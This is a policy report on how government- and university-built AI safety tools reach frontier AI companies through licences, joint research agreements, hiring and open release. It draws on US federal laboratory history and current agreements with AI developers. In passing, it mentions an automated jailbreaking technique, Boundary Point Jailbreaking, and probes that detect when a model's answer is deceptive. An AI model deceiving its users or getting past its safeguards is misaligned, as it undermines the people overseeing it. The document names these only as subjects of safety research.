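# How publicly developed AI safety tools reach AI companies: the evidence from technology transfer

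## Who builds public safety tools, and the four routes to a company

Technology transfer is the movement of a method, tool or invention from the organisation that made it to another that uses it. The term comes from patenting and government laboratories, where the invention is usually a vaccine or a new material. In the past few years, governments have also begun to build artificial intelligence (AI) safety tools, which likewise have to reach the organisations that would use them. A public safety tool is software, a test or a method for making AI safer that comes from a government body, or from a university or laboratory working with public money. The companies that would have to use it are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

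A public body can write a test for dangerous behaviour without asking anyone, but only the developer can run it on a half-trained model, which sits on the developer's computers, or retrain the model if the result is bad. Waiting for the release is a poor substitute because a model can do harm earlier. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse inside the company, theft, and harmful actions by autonomous systems as examples. Governments do sometimes test models before deployment, as the British and American institutes did jointly in 2024 with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI's records from the time. But they needed the companies' consent, and the companies decided what to do about the results.

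### The builders and their tools

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a research body inside the British government. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

Its American counterpart is much smaller and less stable. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST and was founded as the US AI Safety Institute. Carvao (2025) read its renaming in June 2025 as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This section keeps the older abbreviation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the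 centre's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later the same month, the centre did ask for public comment on a draft guide, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Still, a company that builds a CAISI test into its routine can't be sure who will maintain it in two years.

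The US national laboratories are older and far bigger. Some of them, especially the nuclear weapons laboratories, hold secret knowledge that an AI company lacks and could not legally collect. AISI similarly argues that state testers in general can bring national security information into their evaluations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, mostly pays universities and companies to do its research. University groups also get funding from the National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of AI research according to its *Super Intelligence* page. Governments outside the US and UK are also involved. The international network of government institutes that AISI (2026) describes has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore.

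These bodies offer developers three main kinds of tool. One is the evaluation, a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, UK AISI's RealityTest, from June 2026, tests whether a model discloses that it is an AI in response to the kinds of questions real users ask when they suspect they are talking to a machine. The test covers five languages, in both text and speech.

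Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, so that its makers can fix its weaknesses. In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically produces jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid.

Interpretability tools are used to study a model's internal workings, not only its outputs. The simplest example is a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers passing through a model while it writes an answer and estimates from them whether the answer is, say, deceptive. A probe therefore requires access to the model's internals, unlike RealityTest, which requires only a conversation with the model.

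### Four routes

A licence lets a company use an invention while the owner keeps the title, and an exclusive licence lets only one company use it. The usual argument for exclusivity is that someone has to spend heavily before there is anything to sell. The US Department of Commerce once estimated that commercialising a technology costs 10 to 100 times as much as developing and demonstrating it, a figure quoted in the IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute's study of American federal laboratories. A developer that adopts a safety test does not normally intend to sell it, so the argument seems weak for safety tests.

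Under a joint research agreement, people from both organisations work on the same problem. The American form is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, between a federal laboratory and a partner. Both can contribute staff, services and property, and the partner can also contribute cash, but no federal money goes to the partner. According to Schacht (2009), in *Technology Transfer*, a briefing for the US Congress, the laboratory's director may promise the partner, in advance, the rights to whatever the laboratory's employees invent, though the government always keeps a licence for its own needs.

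People carry know-how with them when they change jobs. Schacht thought transfer worked best through direct contact between committed individuals on each side, usually with a "champion" to push it through. At UK AISI, the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. These moves were from company to government, the opposite of the direction a tool needs to go. They may still help, since someone who has worked at a developer has a better idea of what its engineers would accept.

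Open release means publishing a tool with its code so that anyone may use and change it for free. UK AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, this way, and in June 2026 it added an Engineering Playbook with links to more of its code. AISI says a researcher can take one component and an organisation can copy the whole design. Users don't have to sign anything, so nobody has a list of them.

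The American evidence covers these routes unevenly. The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute spoke to people at 13 agencies and 26 laboratories in 2010 and 2011, and it left out publications, conferences and teaching to concentrate on transfer that ends in a commercial product. So we can learn a good deal from its study about licences and CRADAs, but much less about free release, which is how UK AISI distributes much of its software.

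### The law behind the routes

Before 1980, an American government scientist who helped a company use a laboratory's invention could face questions about whether this was part of the job. NASA was the main exception. The Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980 made technology transfer part of every agency's mission and required the major laboratories to set up an office for it, but left open who would pay. Thirty years later, three-quarters of the laboratories and agencies in the study by the IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute named lack of funds as a barrier.

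The Bayh-Dole Act, also passed in 1980, let agencies and government-run laboratories grant exclusive licences on government patents. Before that, they could offer only non-exclusive ones. The Act is better known for letting universities keep the patents on what they invent with federal money. A university group with a patentable interpretability method therefore deals with its university's licensing office rather than the federal government.

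The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 created the CRADA for laboratories that the government owns and runs. It made transfer a responsibility of every laboratory scientist and engineer, and gave inventors at least 15 per cent of the royalties.

In 1989 the National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act extended CRADAs to laboratories that the government owns but a contractor runs. All but one of the Department of Energy's laboratories are in that class, including the ones that design nuclear weapons, so the act allows them to sign a CRADA with an AI company. The term "federal laboratory" is also broad enough that CAISI should have no trouble qualifying. In 2000 a court held that Yellowstone National Park was a federal laboratory and could sign a CRADA with a bioprospecting firm.

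Congress wrote these laws mainly with patents in mind, but most safety tools are software, for which patents take too long to be much use. A contractor-run laboratory can hold copyright in its code, but a government-run laboratory cannot claim copyright in the code its employees write. Staff at one government-run laboratory told the IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute that they got round this by asking the industrial partner to claim the copyright and then sign it over to them. CAISI therefore has almost nothing to license exclusively when its own employees write a test, whereas a contractor-run laboratory that wrote the same test might have plenty.

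Britain has no equivalent series of statutes and no standard contract like the CRADA. A public body and its partner negotiate their own agreement, often a memorandum of understanding, which sets out intentions and is not usually legally binding. UK AISI's December 2025 research agreement with Google DeepMind takes this form. Unlike the US government, the Crown owns the copyright in what its civil servants write as part of their job, so UK AISI could in principle sell rights in its software but chooses to give the software away.

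### What counts as adoption

Schacht considers use of the product the crucial part of a transfer. By that standard, the American record was poor for a long time. Studies up to the 1980s suggested that only about one in ten federally owned patents was ever used, partly because many of the inventions had no commercial application.

Companies use safety tools to different degrees. A company may try a tool once, use it regularly, report the results in its safety documents, or let the results change a decision about a model, which is presumably why the public funded the tool.

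In an invented example, a national laboratory writes GridTest, which measures how well a model can plan an attack on an electricity network. An engineer at a frontier developer downloads it, runs it on last year's model and sends her colleagues a note. The company has now tried GridTest once. Six months later it starts using GridTest regularly, as one of the checks that run automatically on every new version of a model in training. When the model goes on sale, the company prints the score in the model's safety report. GridTest can change a decision only a year after that, when the company rewrites its safety policy to delay the release of any model that scores above 50 per cent until extra safeguards are working.

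The last step is plausible. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this sort. Every policy METR studied for the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises to act. A threshold is of little use without a test that shows when a model has crossed it.

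The numbers that the laboratory can collect may not reflect how the company uses GridTest. Automated checks may download a fresh copy of the software each time they run, so the company could produce thousands of downloads a month without anybody looking at a score. If its security team then stores a copy on the company's own servers, the downloads fall to zero, quite possibly just as GridTest begins to matter. The laboratory may also have signed a CRADA and filed a patent application, but it could have done both even if the engineer had never run the test.

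Official American figures have this weakness. The annual summary for the President and Congress lists each agency's active CRADAs, patents, licences and licence income. Licence income comes closest to measuring use, but a free tool earns none. When the IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute asked laboratory transfer offices how they would define success, most could not give a clear answer. One laboratory did count returning customers, which is a rough measure of regular use.

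Outsiders can see little beyond what companies report, and they find it hardest to tell whether a test changed a decision. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that the institute's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". That may be true, but the government is praising its own institute, and a developer's account of a release it had delayed would be better evidence.

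### What the company would have done anyway

Suppose GridTest does delay a release. The developer might have written a similar test itself. If its engineers had planned one for March and GridTest arrived in January, the public funding made a test available two months earlier, saved the company some salaries, and accounted for any difference in quality. If the test depends on secret knowledge of how power networks fail, the company could never have written it, and the laboratory deserves credit for the whole effect. The downloads, the safety report and the policy would be identical in both cases.

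There is no neat way to establish what a developer would have done without the public tool. The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute warned that the results of transfer are difficult to attribute to a single laboratory even for ordinary inventions, where there are at least sales to count. One could check what a developer was already building when the public tool appeared, or compare early adopters with late ones. But the comparison would not prove much, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they differ in so many other ways.

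A public tool can be useful even if companies could have managed without it. If each developer writes its own test, nobody can compare the scores, and each has some interest in a test that its own models pass. A shared test from outside helps with both problems. Hiring from industry makes it even harder to estimate what public tools add, though, because a researcher who leaves OpenAI for UK AISI and writes an excellent evaluation there might have written it at OpenAI, where it would not have needed transferring.

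## Licensing: when exclusive rights help a tool spread

American technology transfer law developed around licensing, and much of the official data on transfer consists of licence counts. Licensing suits inventions that someone will eventually manufacture and sell, which most safety tools are not.

### From disclosure to royalties

A licence starts with an invention disclosure, a form in which a researcher tells her employer what she has made. The technology transfer office of the laboratory or university then decides whether the invention has enough commercial promise to be worth protecting. If federal money paid for the work, the institution must tell the funding agency in writing that it is keeping ownership, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Actions Needed to Assess U.S. Manufacturing Policy and Protect Technology* (2024). The institution then applies for a patent.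 Software can be licensed without one, because code is protected by copyright as soon as somebody writes it.

Patents take a long time to obtain. At NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, an average of 642 days passed between the disclosure of an invention and the full patent application in fiscal year 2024, according to the Department of Commerce's *Annual Report on Technology Transfer* (2025). Roughly a year of that is normal, since NIST usually files a provisional application first. The patent office then has to examine the application, and by then a frontier developer may have released several new models.

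Meanwhile the transfer office looks for a licensee. Once a company is interested, the two sides negotiate, usually from the office's standard template. They agree whether the licence is exclusive, whether the company may grant sublicences, and what field of use the licence covers, meaning the market or purpose for which the company may use the invention. Payment can include a fee on signing, a minimum sum each year and a royalty, which is normally a share of sales. An exclusive licensee that sells the product in the United States generally has to make it there.

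The company then usually has a lot of work left to develop the invention. Jensen and Thursby (2001), in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, surveyed the licensing offices of 62 American research universities. Almost half of the inventions they licensed were a proof of concept with no prototype, and another 29 per cent had only a laboratory-scale prototype. About 12 per cent were ready for commercial use. The offices thought that 71 per cent could not succeed commercially unless the inventor kept helping.

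The inventor knows things about her method that she never wrote down, and the company can't easily check how hard she is trying to pass them on. If the company pays everything on signing, she has little financial reason to answer its calls a year later. In Jensen and Thursby's model, development goes ahead only if the inventor's income depends on the licensee's output, through royalties or shares in the company. Paying for more research in her laboratory is not enough on its own.

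Much of this applies to AI safety. A university group's interpretability code, which might work on one small model and fail on all others, is a proof of concept in this sense. A developer that wants to run it on a frontier model will probably need help from the person who wrote it. If she gave the code away, she won't earn royalties from its use, so either her employer has to pay for the time she spends helping or the developer has to hire her as a consultant.

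### A dispute from the 1940s

The case for exclusive licences rests on the cost of development. Suppose a laboratory offers a new sensor to anyone who asks, and turning it into a product costs $10 million. The first company to do so shows its rivals how to build the product and that it sells. They then copy it for $1 million and undercut the first company. Every company can foresee this, so each waits for another to go first.

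The National Patent Planning Commission, which the US government set up shortly after Pearl Harbor to consider what to do with wartime patents, took this view. It wrote that "what is available for exploitation by everyone is undertaken by no one", particularly in new fields. In 1947 the Department of Justice disagreed. It argued that the public had already paid for the research, and that an exclusive licensee could charge people for the result or refuse to let them use it. The department wanted to forbid exclusive licences in all but extraordinary circumstances. *Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001), which quotes both reports, says federal policy went back and forth between the two positions for the next 30 years.

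The laws of 1980 adopted the commission's position, but the argument continues. In December 2024, Goff (*Policy Guidance*, 2024) told the national laboratories that the Energy Department's nuclear energy office preferred them to give away the technology it funded or license it non-exclusively. He called exclusive licences "generally counterproductive" to the office's aim of spreading nuclear technology quickly and widely. Laboratories were expected to consult the office before granting one, and the office might consider their licensing records when deciding on future funding. IPWatchdog's *The Department of Energy's Technology Giveaway* (2025) called the memo extraordinary and noted that the office had sent it a month after the presidential election and had not published it at first.

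The commission and the Justice Department were making different guesses about the typical invention. If an invention is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, the commission is right. If companies would take it up anyway, exclusivity only raises the price and shuts people out. Whether exclusivity makes sense for a safety tool therefore depends on which kind of invention it is, and the American record offers some evidence on that.

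### The Energy Department's laboratories after 1980

Jaffe and Lerner studied 23 laboratories that the Energy Department owned between 1977 and 1997, including the nuclear weapons laboratories. They traced about 5,000 patents to these laboratories and looked closely at two of them, Lawrence Livermore in California and one in Idaho. They judged a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it, adjusting for the technology and the year.

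The laboratories' successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to more than 450 in 1993, while their research spending fell in real terms. In 1981 they produced far fewer patents per research dollar than universities did, but by 1993 they had caught up. Universities also patented more after 1980, but the average quality of their patents dropped, apparently because they began to patent more marginal inventions. The quality of the laboratories' patents held steady or rose slightly. This was surprising because a long series of official reports had described the laboratories' transfer efforts as a failure.

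Laboratories that stuck to a few fields seemed to do better. Jaffe and Lerner measured focus with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of a laboratory's patents in each technology class:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A laboratory with all its patents in one class scores 1, and one that spreads them evenly over ten classes scores 0.1. The average fell from 0.27 to 0.15 over the period, equivalent to going from about four equal classes to about seven. The laboratories that spread out most had fewer patents, and other inventors cited those patents less. But these relationships were statistically significant only in the simpler regressions, and Jaffe and Lerner could not tell which way the causation ran. A weak laboratory may branch out because its main work is going badly.

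Licensing grew faster than patenting.

| Fiscal year | Exclusive licences | Non-exclusive licences | Licence income (millions of 1995 dollars) | Research spending (billions of 1995 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 14 | 23 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1990 | 30 | 58 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 1993 | 30 | 378 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 1996 | 82 | 662 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 1997 | 68 | 189 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The reformers had most wanted exclusive licences, which increased about sixfold between 1987 and 1996. But non-exclusive licences increased almost thirtyfold, so the exclusive share fell from 38 per cent to 11 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the importance of non-exclusive licensing, because a laboratory can license the same invention non-exclusively to many companies. The sharp drop in 1997 may reflect a real decline after Congress cut funding for technology transfer, or a change in what the department counted.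 In 1996 the laboratories earned only about $4 million from licences, while doing $3.2 billion of research.

The preference for non-exclusive licences is partly political. Competitors and members of Congress could accuse a laboratory of favouritism if it gave one company sole rights. In 1998, after a dispute over radar patents between Livermore and a small company in Alabama, Alabama congressman Bud Cramer asked three committees to investigate Livermore's transfer work. Livermore's staff advertised their inventions widely and often encouraged companies to accept non-exclusive terms. A government institute that gave one AI company sole use of a safety tool could expect at least as much trouble.

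The Idaho laboratory shows where exclusive rights matter. In 1994 a group led by Lockheed won the contract to run it. Lockheed gave up several million dollars of its annual fee in exchange for a share of licence income, starting at 20 per cent. The laboratory produced no start-ups in 1992 and seven in 1997, when all the department's laboratories together produced 19. Many founders found that they couldn't raise money until they had a licence, but the laboratory wanted to see the money before granting one. By the end of 1997 Lockheed had received about $130,000 from the arrangement, a few per cent of what it had given up.

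This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of exclusivity. The right to grant exclusive licences arrived in the same decade as transfer offices, royalties for inventors and joint research agreements, and any of these changes could have produced the extra patents. Patents and citations also show only that a laboratory produced something other inventors noticed. Jaffe and Lerner wanted research on what companies did with the technology after they got it.

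### How much transfer goes through licences

Other studies suggest that patents and licences account for a small part of what companies learn from public research. *Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) used a 1994 survey in which research managers at American manufacturers rated the ways public research had reached a recent major project. About 41 per cent rated publications and reports as at least moderately important, compared with 36 per cent for informal contact, 18 per cent for patents and about 10 per cent for licences. The main exception was the drug industry, where a single patent can protect a whole product.

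In *Putting Patents in Context*, Agrawal and Henderson (2002) put a similar question to professors in two engineering departments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One was electrical engineering and computer science, among the closest fields to AI that this literature covers. The professors estimated that patents and licences accounted for roughly 7 per cent of the knowledge that left their laboratories, well behind consulting, publications and the hiring of their students. Most of them patented nothing during the study period. These estimates are impressions, and patents and licences could still transfer the most valuable knowledge even if they transfer little of the total. But if the share was this low in engineering, where patents are common, it is probably lower in AI safety, where researchers tend to post their papers and code online.

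The federal figures show a similar pattern. NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer Fiscal Year 2020* (2022) counted 8,865 active licences across 11 agencies, of which 4,087 were for inventions. Some 5,500 licences brought in money, and only about 1,000 of those were exclusive. Total income was $95 million, down from $173 million four years earlier, and more than half of it went to the health department. The laboratories did $64.6 billion of research that year, so licences earned about 15 cents for every $100 of research. Two years later, GAO found 863 active patent licences at the Energy Department's laboratories and other sites, and 548 at universities for inventions that the department had funded.

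NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would lose almost no licensing income by giving its safety tools away. In fiscal 2024 it earned $66,596 from 35 active invention licences and added 130 collections of code to its open-source portal. NIST's *Technology Partnerships Office FY25 Snapshot* lists 26 new licence agreements for the following year, but these include research and evaluation licences, so they may not mean that more technology is reaching the market.

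Companies that take a licence may still benefit from it. Link, Oliver and colleagues (2019), in *Overview and Analysis of Technology Transfer from Federal Agencies and Laboratories*, found that licensees' sales tended to rise afterwards, though they could not rule out other causes. Growing companies may simply be more likely to look for new technology. When asked for an example of a particularly successful transfer, the Army named a vaccine and NIST named its Cybersecurity Framework, a set of guidelines that any company can download and follow for free.

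### Who owns government code

A public body can license software only if it owns rights in it, and the US government has no domestic copyright in what its employees write. GAO's report includes the standard notice to this effect and a warning that some images may belong to other people. Similarly, anyone in the United States could copy the code that CAISI staff wrote for a test, but if the staff borrowed exam questions from a publisher, users may need the publisher's permission to copy them. The government can still claim copyright in the code abroad, because the rule applies only inside the United States.

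The rule does not cover contractor-run laboratories, because the contractor employs their staff. The contractor can claim copyright in the code they write, though it usually needs the Energy Department's permission, and the government keeps the right to use the code. The 2020 licensing figures reflect this difference. Only 816 of the Energy Department's 4,862 active licences were for inventions, and most of the remaining 4,000 or so were probably for software. NIST, which relies on its own employees, had only invention licences. Universities also normally own the code their researchers write with federal grants, and the government has a similar right to use it.

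Crown copyright covers UK AISI's code, so others need its permission to use it. UK AISI released Inspect under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice.

Ownership also allows a public body to set conditions. UK AISI could publish a test on the condition that anyone who passes on a modified version says what they changed. CAISI could not use American copyright to impose that condition on code its own staff had written. But such conditions usually apply only when somebody distributes the code, which makes this difference less important. Most open licences would allow a developer to make the questions easier and run the test privately.

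### Which safety tools need exclusivity

The commission's argument holds only if someone must spend heavily before the tool is useful and can earn the money back by selling the result.

GridTest, the hypothetical test of whether a model can plan an attack on an electricity network, meets neither condition. A developer needs an engineer for perhaps a few weeks to connect the test to its own systems, and has no plans to sell it. Exclusivity would also make the test much less useful, because other developers would have to write their own and nobody could compare the scores. The Justice Department's objection is stronger here than it was for ordinary inventions, because everyone who depends on the electricity network would also lose out.

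The same goes for a defence against jailbreaks. An exclusive licence might give one developer a selling point, but attackers would move to models that lacked the defence.

Interpretability is a better candidate. Suppose a university has a probe that detects deception in one small model, and making it work reliably on many large ones would take ten engineers two years. No developer wants to do this work for its competitors. A start-up might, if it could sell the finished product to all of them, but its investors would ask what would stop a larger company from copying it. The founders in Idaho faced the same problem with the sensor. Without an exclusive licence, the tool might well never be built.

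The effect of an exclusive licence therefore depends on who holds it. A start-up with sole rights wants every developer as a customer, but a developer has a reason to keep the tool from its rivals. The same reasoning could justify an exclusive licence for a testing company that ran GridTest on every developer's models. The company could charge monopoly prices, and its income would depend on the developers it was grading, which is a poor arrangement for a safety test, but all the models would still be tested with the same tool.

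A university can guard against some of this in the contract. It can limit the exclusive rights to a field of use, so that only the start-up may sell the probe to banks and hospitals, while frontier developers get it directly from the university. It can also require the start-up to offer sublicences to any developer on the same terms, and to return the rights if a competitor buys the start-up or it has no working product after three years. The Bayh-Dole Act also lets the government intervene when an exclusive licensee fails to put an invention to use, but no agency did so in the law's first forty years, so a university would be unwise to rely on it.

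Some tools need to be kept secret, but this does not require an exclusive licence. If the questions in GridTest became public, they could end up in developers' training data, and a high score would then be weak evidence of what a model can do. Publishing questions based on classified knowledge of the power network would also be dangerous. Even Goff, who wanted nuclear technology to spread as widely as possible, made an exception for research that the law protects from disclosure. The laboratory can give every frontier developer the same free, non-exclusive licence, which requires them to keep the questions confidential.

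## Joint research agreements: what made them work or fail

A licence covers technology that already exists. When a laboratory and a company both have to work on a tool before the company can use it, they need an agreement about that work. Since 1986, American law has provided a standard one, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

### Money, ownership and secrecy

Suppose a national laboratory and a frontier developer want to extend GridTest, the invented test of attacks on electricity networks, to AI agents that work for days on their own. The laboratory supplies two scientists who know how power networks fail, and the developer supplies engineers, computing time and an unreleased model. Federal money can cover the scientists and their building, but the developer has to pay its own engineers and may also pay some or all of the laboratory's costs. Companies often got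 better terms in the early 1990s. *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators*, Mowery's paper for a National Science Foundation workshop, reports that most of the Energy Department's CRADAs then came with federal support for up to half the project's total cost.

Each side normally keeps what its own employees invent, unless the laboratory has promised the company its share in advance. Since 1996 the law has guaranteed the company at least the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field of use, to anything a laboratory employee helps to invent under the agreement. The drawback for a safety tool is that one developer could end up with sole rights to a method that government scientists helped to create. The guarantee, which the developer can decline, covers only patentable inventions, so it matters more for a new way of reading a model's internals than for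 a list of test questions.

The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that the company brings to the project. It can also withhold the joint results for up to five years, even from freedom of information requests, if they would have been commercially confidential had they come from the company. A developer could therefore let the laboratory study its safeguards without worrying that a rival would obtain the information. But few frontier models stay on sale for five years, so the public might not learn how a model scored until it was no longer in use.

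### The boom of the 1990s

The number of active CRADAs grew about a hundredfold in nine years.

| Fiscal year | Energy Department | Defense Department | All agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | – | 3 | 34 |
| 1990 | 1 | 113 | 460 |
| 1992 | 250 | 277 | 1,078 |
| 1994 | 1,094 | 563 | 2,471 |
| 1996 | 1,677 | 1,086 | 3,688 |
| 1998 | 868 | 1,424 | 3,201 |

Politics drove both the rise and the fall of CRADAs. Congress created them amid fears that American industry was losing to foreign competitors, and the end of the Cold War then left the weapons laboratories in need of new work. The Energy Department pushed its laboratories to sign agreements and helped to pay for them. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and many of them saw subsidies for commercial research as corporate welfare. The department's spending on CRADAs then fell from $346 million in fiscal year 1995 to about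 $94 million in 1999.

The number of active CRADAs at the Energy Department fell by almost half between 1996 and 1998, while the number at all other agencies combined rose by about 320. So companies had not lost interest in CRADAs in general. Many had probably signed with the Energy Department because it paid half the cost. The official figures can't confirm this because, as Mowery complained, they did not show how many agreements ended each year or why.

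Most of NIST's research partners worked with it only once. Chen, Link and Oliver (2018), in *US federal laboratories and their research partners*, examined the agency's partnerships from 1978 to 2014 and found that only the larger establishments partnered with it repeatedly. A returning partner presumably found the first project worthwhile, but a small company may not return because it had only one problem that NIST could help with.

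### Whether companies gained

The most favourable evidence comes from *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2000), which studied a sample of industrial laboratories. Those with CRADAs patented more, and their companies spent more of their own money on research. Without a CRADA, contact with federal laboratories had little effect on patenting and increased only government-funded research. Adams and his colleagues concluded that CRADAs were the main channel through which federal laboratories influenced industrial research. They argued that knowledge moves when the recipient works to get it, and that a CRADA commits both sides to budgets and shared costs.

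Mowery objected that the survey had not counted any agreements. It had asked managers of industrial laboratories how important CRADAs were as a way of getting technology. A manager with one very successful CRADA could have given the same answer as a manager with ten, nine of them useless. A manager whose only CRADA had failed would probably have called CRADAs unimportant. That answer would have put the failed agreement in the comparison group and made CRADAs look better than they were. The survey also covered only publicly traded companies with their own research laboratories, so it missed many small firms. This omission matters less for AI, since every frontier developer has a large research staff.

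Bozeman and Crow, whose 1998 study Mowery also reviews, got a much less favourable result. They looked at more than 330 projects that linked companies with 27 large federal laboratories, and found that CRADAs were considerably less likely than other kinds of cooperation to lead to a product. Older projects in the sample had not done noticeably better than recent ones, so the difference was probably not due to CRADAs being newer. Bozeman and Crow suspected that the Energy Department's laboratories, which accounted for 70 per cent of the projects, had signed agreements with little hope of success because they were under political pressure to sign many.

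The Defense Department later commissioned a pilot study of three military laboratories. According to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows regional innovation policy, the study covered 628 of the 645 CRADAs that the laboratories completed between 1996 and 2018. Of these, 168 (27 per cent) led to sales by the partner, worth $8.7 billion in total, including $4.9 billion to the US military. The laboratories' own department was therefore the biggest customer, which must have made it easier to pick projects that somebody would buy. The summary gives no comparison with similar companies that had no CRADA, so some of the sales might have happened anyway.

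These results are compatible if CRADAs help companies that put effort into them and do little for companies that sign up because a laboratory offered to pay half the cost. None of the studies tested this explanation directly, but the case studies suggest it.

### Five agreements at Livermore

In 1994 and 1995 Ham and Mowery interviewed people on both sides of five CRADAs at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California. Each agreement involved a single company, and the budgets ran from under $1 million to more than $20 million. All the companies thought the laboratory had unique equipment and skills, but the results varied widely, and much of the trouble came from how the agreements worked.

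Joint projects were often delayed before the research began. Scientists from the laboratory and the company would agree informally on a project and then wait for the Energy Department to approve it. Most of the laboratory's teams could not start work until the final approval, and the budgets had no room for a gradual start. Months could pass with little contact, and a project's goals often changed considerably in that time. Negotiations over patents added to the delay. According to Mowery's *Collaborative R&D* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), most of the companies were not particularly interested in patenting the results, but the two sides had to settle the question anyway.

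Funding tended to run out as soon as the laboratory had demonstrated a prototype. This was when the company most needed the laboratory's staff, because turning a prototype into something it could manufacture reliably is difficult technical work. Some laboratory staff kept helping informally without funding.

The smaller projects also got very little of a senior engineer's time, because the laboratory's overhead charges took up so much of their small budgets. One small company was too weak, technically and managerially, to set sensible goals, and the resulting product failed commercially.

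Mowery partly blamed the subsidy. Because headquarters would match what a company contributed, laboratory staff had good reason to sell their services hard. They sometimes raised unrealistic hopes about how soon a company would see results, and they took on work far from a weapons laboratory's strengths. In several cases, researchers ended up doing short-term jobs of little use to the laboratory.

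The companies that did especially well out of their CRADAs had invested heavily in them, rotating staff between the two organisations and spending money on travel and communication. This fits Adams and his colleagues' explanation of their survey results. But these were only five agreements at one laboratory in the programme's early years, and the Energy Department later changed some of the policies that had caused the delays.

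The delays would probably hurt a frontier developer even more than they hurt manufacturers. If approval takes nine months, the model the two sides planned to study may be out of date when they start. The early end of funding would also be a problem, because a test that runs on a government computer is still a prototype for the developer. Somebody has to connect it to the company's training systems and repair the connection whenever those systems change.

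### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chip makers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth that of the deep ultraviolet light the most advanced factories used before. Almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass lenses, so engineers had to design the machines from scratch, using mirrors in a vacuum.

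In 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD set up a joint company, EUV LLC, which signed a CRADA with the Energy Department's Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories. The budget was $250 million over three years. The chip makers paid all the operating costs, provided some expensive equipment, and decided what research to do. Mowery compared the laboratories' role to that of a research contractor.

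This removed several of the problems that he and Ham had found at Livermore. The three laboratories had a reason to cooperate because there was no matching money from headquarters to compete for, and one participant described their cooperation as unusually close. The budget was big enough to get the attention of senior scientists, and the companies could pay for a slower handover at the end. The work was also hard enough to be worth the laboratories' time, since it kept their researchers' skills up to date. The companies held frequent meetings, sent their own people to work at the laboratories and did related research in-house so that they could judge and use the results.

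About three years into the project, Mowery still doubted that the technology would reach the market smoothly. The members of EUV LLC made chips and did not want to make the machines. They were also entitled to two years of exclusive access to the first commercial machines, which gave their competitors a reason to back another technology. That could have left too few customers for the manufacturer to recover its investment. Lucent, a rival chip maker, owned some of the necessary patents and was developing an alternative. Any proposal to license a foreign manufacturer was also sure to cause a political dispute.

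A foreign manufacturer, the Dutch company ASML, commercialised the technology. ASML joined the programme in 1999 and two years later bought Silicon Valley Group, the last big American maker of lithography machines. It then needed nearly two decades, and money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC, to make the technology work reliably in a factory. Samsung and TSMC began mass production with it in about 2019, and ASML became the only company to sell the machines. Intel, which had led the original group, did not use them for mass production until 2023. By then Motorola and AMD had given up their chip factories.

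The project succeeded as technology transfer because the research ended up in the machines that make the world's most advanced chips. It failed to strengthen American equipment makers, and it gave the founding companies no lasting lead. For a safety tool, most of this would be a good outcome. The public would lose little if one developer paid for a test and its rivals were the first to use it widely.

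### The agreements with AI companies

Governments have signed a number of agreements with AI companies since 2024, and few of them are CRADAs.

| Agreement | Legal form | What the partner gives | What the government gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI (2024, since renegotiated) | Memoranda of understanding | Major new models, before and after release | Evaluations and suggested safety improvements |
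| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | Not stated | Models for testing before and after release | Evaluations, joint research and security expertise |
| CAISI with OpenMined (March 2026) | CRADA | Software for computing on confidential data | Research on how to evaluate models |
| NIST's AI consortium (2024) | A CRADA with each member | Expertise, data and tools | Coordination and draft guidance |
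| UK with Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Non-binding memoranda | Priority access to models, data and ideas | AISI's researchers and evaluations |
| UK with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere (2025) | Memoranda of understanding | Cooperation with AISI, including technical information from OpenAI | AISI's researchers and evaluations |
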